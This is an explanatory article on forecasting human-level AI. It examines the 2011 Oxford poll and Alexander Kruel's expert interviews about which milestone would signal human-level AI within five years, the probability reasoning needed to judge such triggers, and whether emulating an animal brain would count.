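# Naming a milestone after which human-level AI would follow within five years

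## What would a milestone have to do to show that human-level AI is five years away?

Since the 1950s, the long-term goal of research on artificial intelligence (AI) has been to build a machine that can do whatever a human mind can do. Most forecasts about that goal give a date. In January 2011, a poll at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence included a different kind of question: whether attendees could think of any event that would make them expect human-level machines within five years of its happening.

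*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defined human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, explicitly including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is now the more common name for roughly the same thing. Sandberg and Bostrom already used the two terms interchangeably, but researchers still dispute what should count as AGI.

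Other forecasters define human-level AI differently, which affects whether a milestone falls within five years of it. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, proposed a much stricter definition. His HLMI would have to do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list at least as well as the median person paid to do each one. It would get at most six months of training per job and could cost up to 10,000 times as much as that person. He also pointed out that a machine would probably be far better than humans at most jobs by the time it matched them at the last one. The same milestone might therefore come two years before HLMI on a loose definition and seven years before it on a strict one.

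A milestone is a recognisable event in AI or a related science, such as a program passing a named test. A trigger is a milestone that someone claims will be followed by human-level AI within five years. The window is the five years after the trigger occurs.

The answer to the date question is P(HLMI by some year), while the answer to the trigger question is a conditional forecast, P(HLMI within five years, given that the milestone has been reached). People can agree on either one and disagree on the other. Someone who expects HLMI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2090 may both accept that a machine with the abilities of a seven-year-old child would put HLMI less than five years away. They disagree only about when that machine will arrive. Two people who both expect HLMI in 2050 may be watching for entirely different milestones.

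People want a trigger because some preparation is expensive, and dates are a poor guide to when it should begin. Muehlhauser's 70% interval for the time to HLMI ran from 10 to 120 years. With a range that wide, a government could waste money by retraining half its workforce a century early, or start too late because it waited for certainty. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, add that surveys of dates don't show why experts disagree, what would change their minds or which developments deserve attention now. A good trigger would let a government delay expensive preparation until it had a specific reason to begin.

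### Four demands

A useful trigger has to come well before HLMI. The 2011 wording sets only an upper limit on the gap, so a milestone reached three weeks before HLMI would qualify but give too little warning to be useful. Cremer and Whittlestone concede that the idea of a warning sign assumes some lag between one advance and the next, and that in some cases the lag may be very short. Economic signs tend to come late. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities*, a forum post from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4, considers using the replacement of human staff as a milestone and calls it a trailing indicator, because firms are slow to make such changes even when the technology is ready.

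A milestone should also give few false alarms, meaning triggers that aren't followed by HLMI within the window. The same post describes two ways in which false alarms arise. Sometimes people choose a proxy, an easily marked task that goes along with a wider ability in humans but not necessarily in machines. For example, GPT-4 could pass the bar exam while lacking much of what a practising lawyer needs. Sometimes a machine technically meets the milestone by a fluke. The milestone "first book written by a computer" was met in 1984, when a program called Racter produced a volume of whimsical prose that was probably published because a computer had written it. Similarly, an AI could get an anonymous contribution accepted by an open-source software project just by correcting the spelling in the comments.

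The opposite failure is a missed alarm, where HLMI arrives but the trigger never occurs. Anyone waiting for a complete computer simulation of a brain will get no warning if engineers reach HLMI without copying biology.

Finally, observers have to be able to tell that the milestone has happened, which requires both clear wording and access to the system. When Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership in October 2025, they agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that this leaves open how the panel would decide. Access may be the harder part. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies,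 universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use, out of public sight. People outside a company might therefore not learn that its private systems had reached a milestone, even a well-defined one.

These demands conflict. HLMI would almost certainly follow "a machine that can do 99% of human cognitive tasks" within five years, and could hardly arrive without it, but that milestone would give almost no warning. An early milestone, such as the first computer that could play a legal game of chess, would give decades of notice, and every path to HLMI would pass it, but it wouldn't show when HLMI was five years away.

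A longer list of triggers has the same problem. If any one of ten events counts, HLMI is less likely to arrive without warning, but any of the ten could be a false alarm. Requiring all ten makes false alarms rare, but it also makes a timely warning unlikely.

Making a milestone more concrete can also weaken its connection to what people care about. Field and colleagues asked their interviewees about "red lines", which are similar to triggers: limits that should prompt a large response from developers or governments if crossed. A forecasting researcher told them, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from what people actually fear. Another interviewee said that a line set too early could hold back useful work and one set too late would be useless when needed.

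Some survey evidence suggests that a milestone can be easy to judge without being informative about when HLMI will arrive. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which machine-learning researchers forecast both HLMI and a set of milestones, such as an AI writing a best-selling novel. The survey's designers chose milestones that would be easy to judge and would reveal something important about progress. Yet in the main sample, the researchers' milestone forecasts did not correlate significantly, in the statistical sense, with their HLMI forecasts. Each person forecast only three milestones, so the survey could have missed a modest correlation. Still, if respondents had seen these milestones as anything like triggers for HLMI, those who expected them early should have expected HLMI early too.

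### How strong the evidence has to be

Probability theory puts a number on what a trigger must achieve. It is easiest to work in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1:4, one case for and four against, and an 80% chance is odds of 4:1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the milestone if HLMI follows ÷ chance of seeing it if HLMI does not follow)

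Suppose the chance of human-level AI within some five-year period is 20%, and the milestone has to raise it to 80%. The odds must go from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. The milestone must therefore be 16 times as likely to occur if human-level AI follows within five years as if it does not.

Imagine 100 situations like the one just described, with HLMI following in 20 of them. A milestone of the required strength might appear in 16 of those 20 and in only 4 of the other 80. HLMI would then follow in 16 of the 20 situations where the milestone appears, or 80%. It would also follow in 4 of the 80 situations where the milestone doesn't appear, so the milestone's absence would lower the chance of HLMI following from 20% to 5%.

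A weaker milestone, with a factor of 3, might occur in 12 of the 20 situations where HLMI follows and in 16 of the 80 where it doesn't. It would raise the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a chance of about 43%. Someone who announced "HLMI within five years" each time it occurred would be wrong in 16 of 28 cases, even though most forecasters would call the milestone very impressive evidence because it more than doubles the probability.

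The starting point matters as much as the factor.

| Chance of HLMI in the window before the milestone | Chance after a factor of 3 | Chance after a factor of 16 | Factor needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 33% | about 130 |
| 20% | 43% | 80% | 16 |
| 50% | 75% | 94% | 4 |

The top row roughly matches the 2011 poll, if one spreads its median estimate of a 10% chance by 2028 evenly over the years. Someone with those views who named a trigger with 80% confidence was claiming that it would multiply the odds of human-level AI within five years by about 130. For someone who already put the chance at 50%, the event would only need to multiply the odds by 4, so the same event can be a poor trigger for one person and an adequate one for another.

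HLMI does not exist yet, so there is no record of how often a given milestone precedes it, and the numerator of these factors rests on judgement alone. There is slightly more evidence for the denominator, because people can at least count the milestones that have passed without HLMI following.

The probability a forecaster gives HLMI also limits the probability they can give a strong trigger. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used this limit to check whether its forecasters' answers were coherent. The probability of the final outcome must exceed the probability of the indicator multiplied by the probability of the outcome given the indicator. Someone who gives HLMI a 20% chance, and would raise that to 80% after the milestone, must therefore give the milestone less than a 25% chance. Someone who starts at 3% and would also rise to 80% must give it less than 4%.

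This is why McCaslin and colleagues score an indicator by combining how far it would move a forecast with how likely it is to happen. An event that would settle the question but almost certainly won't happen scores close to zero. They interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters, wrote 75 questions from the interviews and had eight forecasters with strong track records rate the most promising. The best question removed, on average, about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty about the final outcome, which was human extinction caused by AI before 2100. The best of the popular questions from public forecasting sites removed less than 0.3%. These numbers don't carry over to the five-year question, because extinction is much further off and much less likely than HLMI, and eight raters are very few. But the results do suggest that informative indicators are hard to find even when people look for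 them.

An 80% trigger may be higher than necessary, however. If preparing costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, it is worthwhile once the chance of HLMI in the window passes 10%. A government that starts at 3% should act on the milestone that multiplies the odds by 16, which raises the chance to 33%, but not on the one that multiplies them by 3, which raises it to only 8%. A government that starts at 20% should already be preparing. Cremer and Whittlestone also favor a low threshold, arguing that it is better to spend a little too much on watching false signs than to miss a real one. Their argument is persuasive for monitoring, which is cheap, but weaker for measures that stop research or close off products. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees objected that developers may cross a line that had looked momentous and find that little has changed, in which case a rule against crossing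 it would have prevented real progress.

### Symptoms and causes

A milestone can be evidence that HLMI is near either as a symptom of progress or as a cause of it. A high score on a broad test of reasoning would be a symptom, since it may show how far the underlying technology has come but doesn't cause further progress. A milestone is a cause if it makes further advances easier. The odds calculation is the same for both, and McCaslin and colleagues did not require their indicators to be causes.

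Symptoms and causes fail as milestones in different ways, though. A symptom is trustworthy only while machines reach it by the route that made it informative. Chess once looked like a sign of general reasoning because the two seem connected in people, but programs then learned to play superbly by searching through possible moves. Developers can make almost any test uninformative in the same way by training a system for it. A cause is harder to undermine like this, because an advance that makes other advances possible does so however its inventors arrived at it.

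Cremer and Whittlestone propose a method for finding abilities that would lead to further progress. Experts list the abilities that machines still lack, draw arrows from each ability to those that depend on it, and look for abilities that have many outgoing arrows or that block the way to something important. As a trial, they drew such a map for high-level machine intelligence, which they define as average adult performance on the main cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. They took the missing abilities from interviews with 25 experts. Flexible memory was one of the abilities they identified as pivotal, because they thought it would make continual learning and the revision of old beliefs possible. They drew the arrows themselves, without a panel, and call the result far from definitive.

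AI that can do AI research is the clearest candidate for a milestone that would help cause HLMI, because its output would include better AI researchers. One scientist at a leading company told Field and colleagues that once models can judge their own work well enough, human time will no longer limit progress. Other constraints would remain, and the supply of computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews. AI that does research could therefore speed up progress and still not bring HLMI within five years. If it did, it would do so by accelerating all the work that followed, and the stronger that effect, the less of the five years people would have to act.

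## Who asked the question, and what did people answer?

Sandberg and Bostrom ran their poll on 16 January 2011 at the Winter Intelligence conference of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group where both worked. They got 35 forms back, a response rate of about 41%. Eight respondents worked in AI or robotics, eight in computer science or engineering and six in philosophy, and the rest came from other fields, including neuroscience, literature and business. Most had thought about the subject before. On a five-step scale from "not at all" to "major research focus", their average answer was just short of "minor research focus".

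The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150. For the 50% date, the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two of the 35 respondents gave answers implying that HLMI would never arrive.

The trigger question came fourth on the form, with four blank lines under it. Sandberg and Bostrom's report prints 24 answers as a plain list, without sorting them or commenting on them. If each came from a different person, 11 of the 35 left the lines empty. Sorted by what they name, the answers look like this:

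| What the respondent named | Answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| An animal-level mind or a copied brain | 10 | Rat-level intelligence; a full emulation of a dog |
| AI that does research | 4 | A human-level AI researcher; the world's best chess program, if an AI wrote it |
| A child-level mind | 3 | A toddler; a child of seven or eight |
| A test against or in front of people | 3 | Winning an Oxford Union-style debate; the Turing test |
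| A particular mental ability | 3 | Transferring abstract skills |
| Hardware or other technology | 3 | Large quantum computers; advanced nanotechnology |
| Scientific understanding | 2 | Agreement on the brain's core algorithms |
| A measured trend | 2 | A sound intelligence measure on which AI is heading for human level |
| No milestone | 2 | "No." |
| Already passed | 1 | |

Six answers belong in more than one row, so the column adds up to 33. A few could also be classified differently. For example, one person wrote "systems bootstrap" next to the transfer of abstract skills. This may mean a program that improves itself, which would put the answer with AI research.

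### What the Oxford respondents had in mind

Animals were by far the most popular choice. Eight of the ten answers in that row mention whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Respondents chose a mouse, a dog, a monkey, a primate or simply a mammal, and one didn't name a species. The other two respondents specified only a level of ability, a rat's or an ape's, reached by any method.

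Two people named a monkey emulation as the milestone but attached conditions. One would count it only if it performed like a monkey, not if it merely ran. The other would count it only "without legal regulation in place", presumably because a law could prevent anyone from then emulating a human. No other answer on the list allows for governments reacting to the milestone. The same person would also have accepted an AI at the level of a chimpanzee or a crow, if its makers had built it from scientific theory rather than by copying a brain.

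The popularity of emulation is a little surprising, because only 8 of 32 people chose it as the most likely route when asked on the same form how closely the first HLMI would resemble a human brain. Twelve expected a machine inspired by the brain and twelve expected something completely artificial. The eight who expected emulation may have been keener than the rest to answer the trigger question. Or some people may have thought emulation was an unlikely route but an unusually clear signal, since a working emulation of a monkey brain would leave little doubt about what to do next. We can't tell, because the report doesn't link one person's answers across questions. Either way, most respondents expected HLMI to come by another route, so for them this trigger carried a high risk of a missed alarm.

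We can also infer from the dates how these people imagined progress. A respondent who shared the median forecast, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, and who was sure of their trigger must have thought there was at least a 50% chance that the trigger would not have happened by 2045. If the trigger was a rat-level machine, they were picturing three decades or more of work to reach the level of a rat, and then less than five years to reach that of a human. That only makes sense if the hard part of intelligence is something that all mammals share.

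The three people who chose a child had a similar view, but with a shorter last step to adult-level AI. Two named a toddler, and the third predicted that once researchers can match a child of seven or eight, adult-level AI will follow within five years.

The four research answers sound alike but require very different abilities. A human-level AI researcher can by definition do the work that leads to better AI. An artificial mathematician as good as the best human could excel at proofs but be unable to build anything. "Artificial computer scientists" who invent useful new algorithms fall somewhere in between. The chess answer is the least demanding of the four, since an AI could write an excellent chess program without being able to write much else.

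Respondents disagreed about whether passing a Turing test would be enough. In this test, a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell the machine from a person. One respondent accepted a pass on its own as a trigger. Another also wanted a demonstration of both logical reasoning and creative or critical thinking, evidently suspecting that a machine could pass without much of either. One respondent proposed an Oxford Union-style debate, in which a speaker has to persuade an audience against a live opponent.

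Some answers are closer to forecasts than events. One person asked for well-validated measures of intelligence with a "linear projection to human level". Another asked for a universal measure of intelligence on which the human level was known, and data as good as the record of chess programs showing that AI would pass that level in three years. Chess was a natural model because ratings put people and programs on one scale, and the programs' climb was easy to extrapolate. But anyone who accepts that AI will pass the human level in three years already expects HLMI within five. The answer also assumes a measure that everyone trusts, which is the hard part to get. The same respondent also listed molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, if experts confidently expected it within two years, so a forecast about one technology would trigger a forecast about another.

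The remaining abilities are harder to interpret. One person named a single model or robot that combines simulated mental functions with interaction with its surroundings. Another described a machine that starts with a set of similar things, such as dining chairs or the students in a class, and gradually learns to recognise individual ones without revising its categories. Neither explained why HLMI would follow so soon. The form had four lines for the answer and no request for reasons, and hardly anyone gave them.

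Many respondents wrote lists, and it isn't always clear whether they wanted every item or any one of them. The person who mentioned nanotechnology made this clear by starting with "Any of". Someone else used only commas to separate three items: a 1,024-bit quantum computer, ordinary computers delivering an exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) per dollar, and toddler-level intelligence. If these are alternatives, cheap hardware would be enough, even if nobody knew what to run on it. If the respondent wanted all three, toddler-level intelligence is the most important condition.

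One person answered that the milestone had already been passed, because "otherwise such discussion amongst ourselves would not have been funded". Taken literally, this answer implies HLMI by January 2016 at the latest. But the earliest year any respondent gave for a 50% chance was 2030, so this person was either joking or contradicting their own forecast.

### The same words, put to specialists

Brent Allsop put the question online in 2011, as a topic called "Human Level AI Milestone?" on Canonizer, a website for open surveys. Users sign up to support camps, each with a written statement of its view. They can revise the statement later, so a camp could record how it reacts when a milestone passes.

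Alexander Kruel, who posted on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, put the question to individual experts instead. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates his interviews to 2011–2013 and reprints the email he sent. Kruel told recipients that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic position and wanted to learn how academics saw the risks of AI. The trigger question came near the end of his early lists, after questions about human extinction and superintelligence. He left out Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which turned out to matter, but otherwise copied their wording almost exactly.

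Fourteen people answered the trigger question in the interviews on LessWrong. The last column gives the date by which each person thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving.

| Expert | Answer to the trigger question | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Finin | Passing a well-constructed, open-ended Turing test | In 100 years |
| Hector Levesque | Reading as well as a 10-year-old | "No idea" |
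| Shane Legg | Learning a very wide range of games from perception, with transfer between them | 2028 |
| Donald Loveland | A "pure" learning program that wins at *Jeopardy!* | Over 100 years |
| Leo Pape | Robots beating professional footballers | At least several hundred years |
| Michael Littman | "Slightly subhuman intelligence?" | 2062 |
| Nils Nilsson | No single milestone | 2050, for 80% of human jobs |
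| David Plaisted | Depends on many abilities interacting | None given |
| Peter Bentley | Too many advances needed to list | None given |
| Brandon Rohrer | None, though one robot milestone might mean 20 years | 2052 |
| Pat Hayes | None; AI has no milestones | Rejected the question |
| William Uther | "Human-level intelligence" is undefined | Rejected the question |
| Abram Demski | None; such predictions have mostly been wrong | 2027 |
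| Richard Carrier | None, barring a wholly unexpected discovery | 2040 |

Eight of the fourteen experts declined to name a trigger. In Oxford, only two of the 24 printed answers were refusals, although some people who left the lines blank may have meant the same thing. The setting probably explains part of the difference. The Oxford forms were anonymous and went to people who had chosen to spend a day or more on machine intelligence, while Kruel's experts answered a stranger's email under their own names.

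Nilsson, a founder of the field who taught at Stanford, refused to name a milestone because he thought human intelligence involves so many different abilities that AGI would need many technologies, each with its own milestones. Plaisted and Bentley, computer scientists in North Carolina and London, gave shorter versions of the same answer. If they are right, nobody can say in advance which of these abilities AI will gain last.

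Hayes and Uther objected to the question's end point, human-level AI. Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, denied that intelligence has levels. He said machines had been superhuman in some ways for years and would remain unlike humans in others. Uther made much the same complaint throughout his interview, and in answer to the trigger question he wrote that he still didn't know what Kruel meant by human-level intelligence. A definition like the one on the Oxford form might have helped him, though probably not Hayes. Demski, then a doctoral student in California, thought it would be a mistake to make a prediction because predictions about AI had mostly been wrong.

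Demski named no trigger, yet a few questions earlier he had given three dates for human-level AI: a 10% chance by 2017, 50% by 2027 and 90% by 2062. He added that his numbers shifted by a factor of two while he thought about them. Nilsson, Rohrer and Carrier also gave a full set of dates and no trigger. Levesque had no idea when human-level AI would come, but he knew what he would expect to see shortly before it. Some people find it easier to give a date than a trigger, perhaps because they can average over every route to human-level AI when estimating a date but have to pick one route to name a trigger.

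### Reading, games and a well-trained dog

None of the six who named a milestone chose an animal or a brain emulation, the favourite in Oxford. Three chose language, or something close to it. Levesque gave the plainest answer in the series, reading comprehension at the level of a 10-year-old. Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wanted a "well constructed", open-ended Turing test, which suggests that he didn't trust every version. Loveland, a retired specialist in automated proof, clearly didn't think an easy version would be enough. He expected a machine to pass the test in its simplest form in perhaps 20 years, but thought that full replacements for humans would probably take more than 100.

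Loveland asked for a "pure" learning program in his own answer, which he followed with three question marks. He was presumably trying to rule out the kind of engineering behind Watson, the IBM computer that beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, a month after the Oxford conference. Watson hadn't impressed Michael Dyer, another of Kruel's experts. He explained that it could search a mass of text for the name that best matched a clue without understanding the question, but couldn't read a children's story and say what the characters wanted.

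Other experts in the series, whom Kruel didn't ask for a milestone, gave views on what would follow once machines could understand what they read. Paul Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of Arizona, was quite sure that such a machine would become vastly more productive than humans within days, weeks or months, but he thought it was still far out of reach. Monica Anderson, who ran a company working on language understanding, gave a 50% chance that a program would understand language like a 14-year-old by 2018. She expected one that matched humans at science and engineering eight years later, in 2026. Eray Ozkural, a computer scientist, expected an AI that could read and write at primary-school level to learn a lot by itself, but his optimistic estimate for training one in basic science was ten years and $10 million.

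People who agreed that reading was an important milestone expected human-level AI to follow it in anywhere from a few days to a decade. If Cohen is right, Levesque's milestone would come almost too late to be useful, and if Ozkural is right, human-level AI would not follow it within five years.

Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made the most technical proposal. He thought that "we'll be getting close" when a machine can learn a very wide range of games through something like eyes and hands, and can apply what it understands from one game to another. These conditions exclude a program whose makers typed in the rules, and one that starts from nothing with every new game, however many it masters. A LessWrong user gave a similar but simpler answer to the trigger question: a program that beats a chess master without having been designed for chess.

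"Getting close" is vaguer than "within five years", and Legg may have chosen it for that reason. On the last day of 2011 he published a separate forecast that gave 2025 as the single most likely year for human-level AGI. He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had mostly taught itself basic vision, hearing, movement and language. That put the proto-AGI at least five years before his most likely date for human-level AGI. Laurent Orseau, who worked on the theory of general AI, allowed even longer for a similar last stage. He hoped that researchers would know by 2025 that they had built the core of an AGI, and thought it would then need at least 5 and at worst 20 more years of engineering and learning to reach human level in most domains.

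Pape, who worked on robot learning in Switzerland, wrote only that he "would be impressed" by robots that beat professional footballers, and that the real challenge would be finding humans willing to be tackled by metal. He thought human-level intelligence required a body. The Oxford definition covers only cognitive tasks, so under it HLMI could arrive before robots could play football well.

Rohrer and Carrier refused the five-year window but were willing to discuss longer ones. Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, said that a robot able to learn from experience in a complex, unstructured environment might mean that human-level AI was 20 years off. Carrier, a historian, was the only person in either project to attach probabilities to a milestone. His was AI at the level of a well-trained dog:

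| Time after dog-level AI | Chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 10% |
| Within 10 years | 25% |
| Within 20 years | 50% |
| Within 40 years | 90% |

Someone in Oxford had named a full dog emulation as a milestone after which human-level AI would follow within five years. Carrier gave only a 10% chance that it would follow a dog-level machine that soon. He also put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2020 and 50% by 2040, an average rise of ten percentage points every five years, so a dog-level machine would have left his forecast about the same as for any five-year stretch of the 2020s or 2030s. He thought the five-year chance would rise above 33% if a breakthrough in circuit design put virtually unlimited processing power on a desktop, but he considered such a discovery very unlikely.

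Littman, who had worked in AI for almost 25 years, mostly on how machines learn from reward, jokingly named "slightly subhuman intelligence" as the milestone. His answer undermines the question more than any other, because on his view the only reliable milestone is a machine already close to human level. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, he describes human intelligence as many layers of interacting subsystems, most of them hard to get right. Fixing one of the last few would bring the whole system closer to human level but barely improve its visible abilities. He therefore expected the final five years to be "pretty boring", like a person's development between 12 and 17, with milestones that would seem minor next to the rapid gains of the early years.

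The argument is good if progress comes from fixing parts one at a time, but weaker if the other parts depend on the last missing one, since fixing that one could improve everything at once. Several readers disagreed with him for simpler reasons. One pointed out that the years from 12 to 17 had been among the most exciting of their life.

### How the question disappeared

Kruel changed his questionnaire over time. *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* shares some questions with Kruel's interview with Stan Franklin, a computer scientist in Memphis. Franklin's short list covered risk and self-improvement but had no trigger question. Kruel asked most of the other early interviewees the trigger question but left it out of the final version.

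In between, LessWrong readers had complained that the phrase "human-level" was causing problems, and the experts' replies supported the complaint. Kruel replaced it with AI "roughly as good as humans" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. After another reader objected that no machine would match people at all four at once, he added "or better, perhaps unevenly". One reader thought the answers improved a lot after the old phrase was removed. Uther, who had answered both versions, said that asking about automated science was much clearer than asking about human-level AGI.

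The final list in Gyrodiot's collection has six questions, on dates, how hard it would be to go beyond human ability, academic research, self-improvement, safety research and extinction. None is about a milestone. The timing was unlucky, because the new wording would have suited the trigger question better than the old wording did. A researcher can picture a skill such as programming being five years away. Of the people who received the newer questions, only Uther had also answered the trigger question, and he answered its vaguer form.

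### How far to trust the answers

Neither Kruel nor Sandberg and Bostrom asked people how sure they were of their triggers. This is odd in the case of the Oxford form, where Sandberg and Bostrom asked for numbers almost everywhere else. They asked for probabilities for the kind of organisation that would build HLMI, how well it would turn out, and whether Watson would win at *Jeopardy!* the following month. For the trigger question, they asked only what people would "expect".

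The word "expect" can imply very different probabilities. Suppose someone starts with a 3% chance of HLMI in the window, roughly like the median respondent. If "expect" means just over half, say 51%, the milestone has to multiply the odds by about 34. If it means 95%, the factor is more than 600. Two people who both wrote "rat level intelligence" could therefore be making claims that differ in strength by a factor of 18. The respondent who wrote "Not with sufficient confidence" may have had as good a candidate as anyone else but required a higher probability before naming it.

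The samples are a problem too. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to be very cautious about the results, partly because the conference had drawn visiting groups whose members presumably thought alike. A few such colleagues could account for much of the enthusiasm for emulated animals. Sandberg wrote in a blog post, *When will we get our robot overlords?* (Anders3, 2011), that a small study of a self-selected group "doesn't prove anything in particular". He noted that the study's dates fitted those from earlier surveys, including one at the AGI-09 conference, but suggested that the people who answer such surveys tend to share a mental model. If so, the agreement between surveys is weaker evidence for those dates than it seems.

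Kruel's selection was looser still. He said he wrote to well-known researchers, people listed on Wikipedia, people he found by searching for technical terms and anyone readers suggested, and that he published every answer he had permission to publish. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, was the first person he contacted and never replied. Kruel printed replies from eleven others without names, and most of them explained why they wouldn't answer. One thought human-level AI would never be a single identifiable event. Another said the field was stuck until someone comparable to Newton or Einstein turned up. People with these views would doubt that a trigger exists, and the count of fourteen doesn't include them.

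Not everyone who replied took much care. Franklin asked Kruel to warn readers that his answers were "strictly half-baked". Littman later admitted that he had been "mostly being cheeky" with his 10% date of 2050, which he got by extrapolating a line from the progress of algorithms for a famous logic puzzle. He had run a similar survey of his colleagues at Princeton in 2001, and thought that such surveys reveal more about researchers' state of mind than about the future.

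The answers are more useful as a list of candidate milestones than as a vote. Ten respondents chose animals and three chose children, but the next conference might have reversed those numbers. The suggestions themselves matter more, because they came from people who had thought about the question for some time, and each one, whether a rat, a debate, a reading child or an artificial mathematician, can be checked against what has happened since. Neither project went back to its respondents to do that, and it would be difficult for the Oxford poll because the forms were anonymous. Kruel's fourteen respondents gave their names, so someone could still ask Levesque whether any machine now reads like a 10-year-old, and whether he would start counting the five years from the day one did.

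## Would an emulated animal brain or a child-level machine mean that human-level AI is near?

The likely argument for choosing an emulated mouse, dog or monkey as a trigger is that all mammal brains consist of similar cells connected in similar ways. If a computer copy of a mouse's brain behaves like a mouse, then the copying method works and leaves out nothing essential. Copying a human brain would take the same method on a larger scale, and nobody would have to understand how thinking works. A faithful copy of a human brain would be HLMI almost by definition, since it could do whatever mental work the original could.

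The conference organizers were also familiar with emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom had published a technical roadmap for it in 2008, three years before their poll.

### How to copy a brain

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed developments since that roadmap. In the process they describe, researchers first record a living animal's neurons with electrodes, or with molecules that glow when a neuron is active. Researchers can also use light to switch chosen neurons on and off and watch how the others respond.

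Researchers next map the wiring, a process that destroys the brain. They preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of every neuron and of the synapses where neurons connect.

Modellers then turn the map into equations. In the simplest common model, a neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge and fires when the total reaches a threshold. More detailed models track the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane. Both kinds of model require numbers that the map doesn't contain, such as the strength of each synapse.

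Finally, they check the copy. They can compare its activity with recordings they didn't use to build it, or connect it to a simulated body and see whether it behaves like the animal.

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original; otherwise they call it a simulation. A chatbot trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if you asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The argument from mice to humans works only if the mouse brain is emulated, because a program that merely imitates a mouse doesn't show that anyone can copy a brain.

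### Is it only a matter of scale?

A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a macaque monkey about 6.4 billion and a human about 86 billion. Suppose the computing power needed is proportional to the number of neurons, and the first emulation of each species takes the most powerful computer of its day. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the leading AI supercomputers became 2.5 times as powerful each year between 2019 and 2025. If that continues, the wait for a human emulation is:

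years = log(human neurons ÷ animal neurons) ÷ log(2.5)

| Animal | Neurons | Doublings to reach a human brain | Years at 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 19.2 | 14.5 |
| Mouse | 71 million | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 3.7 | 2.8 |

On computing power alone, the monkey meets the five-year test but the mouse doesn't. An animal would need about 880 million neurons to meet it. The mouse still fails under reasonable changes to the inputs. Pilz and colleagues' 90% interval for the growth rate, 2.4 to 2.7, gives 7.1 to 8.1 years for the mouse. *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* reports only 50.5 million neurons in one laboratory strain, which would add a few months.

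The result for the macaque is less secure, because only about half of the growth came from better chips. The rest came from companies installing 1.6 times as many chips each year. A project that couldn't expand this way would rely on better chips alone, which also give about 1.6 times growth a year, and would need about 5.5 years to get from a macaque to a human.

But computing power may not be the constraint. The web summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, estimates that a human-scale model with simple neurons needs about 10 billion billion calculations per second. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had a theoretical peak 20 times higher. The estimate is very rough (the summary's figure for a mouse is at least 50 times the one in the full report), and more detailed neurons would need more power. Researchers have already run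 simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but these were feasibility tests and didn't use a real person's wiring, which nobody has mapped. Zanichelli and colleagues think the hardware problems for mammal brains are now memory and the speed of the links between chips.

Scanning is much further behind. The largest densely mapped piece of a mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. A human brain has 2,000 to 3,500 times the volume of a mouse brain.

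Scanning may soon become much cheaper. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion essay to the report, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost between $7 billion and $21 billion, nearly all of it for human proofreading. The essay estimates that $100 million and about five years would now be enough. The savings would come from swelling the tissue enough to use light microscopes, labelling neurons in different colours and leaving most proofreading to AI.

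At that price per cubic millimetre, scanning a human brain would still cost between $200 billion and $400 billion. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will cost about $200 billion, so the sum is conceivable, but only for a very large project. To scan a human brain for the price of scanning a mouse brain within five years, the cost per cubic millimetre would have to fall almost fivefold every year.

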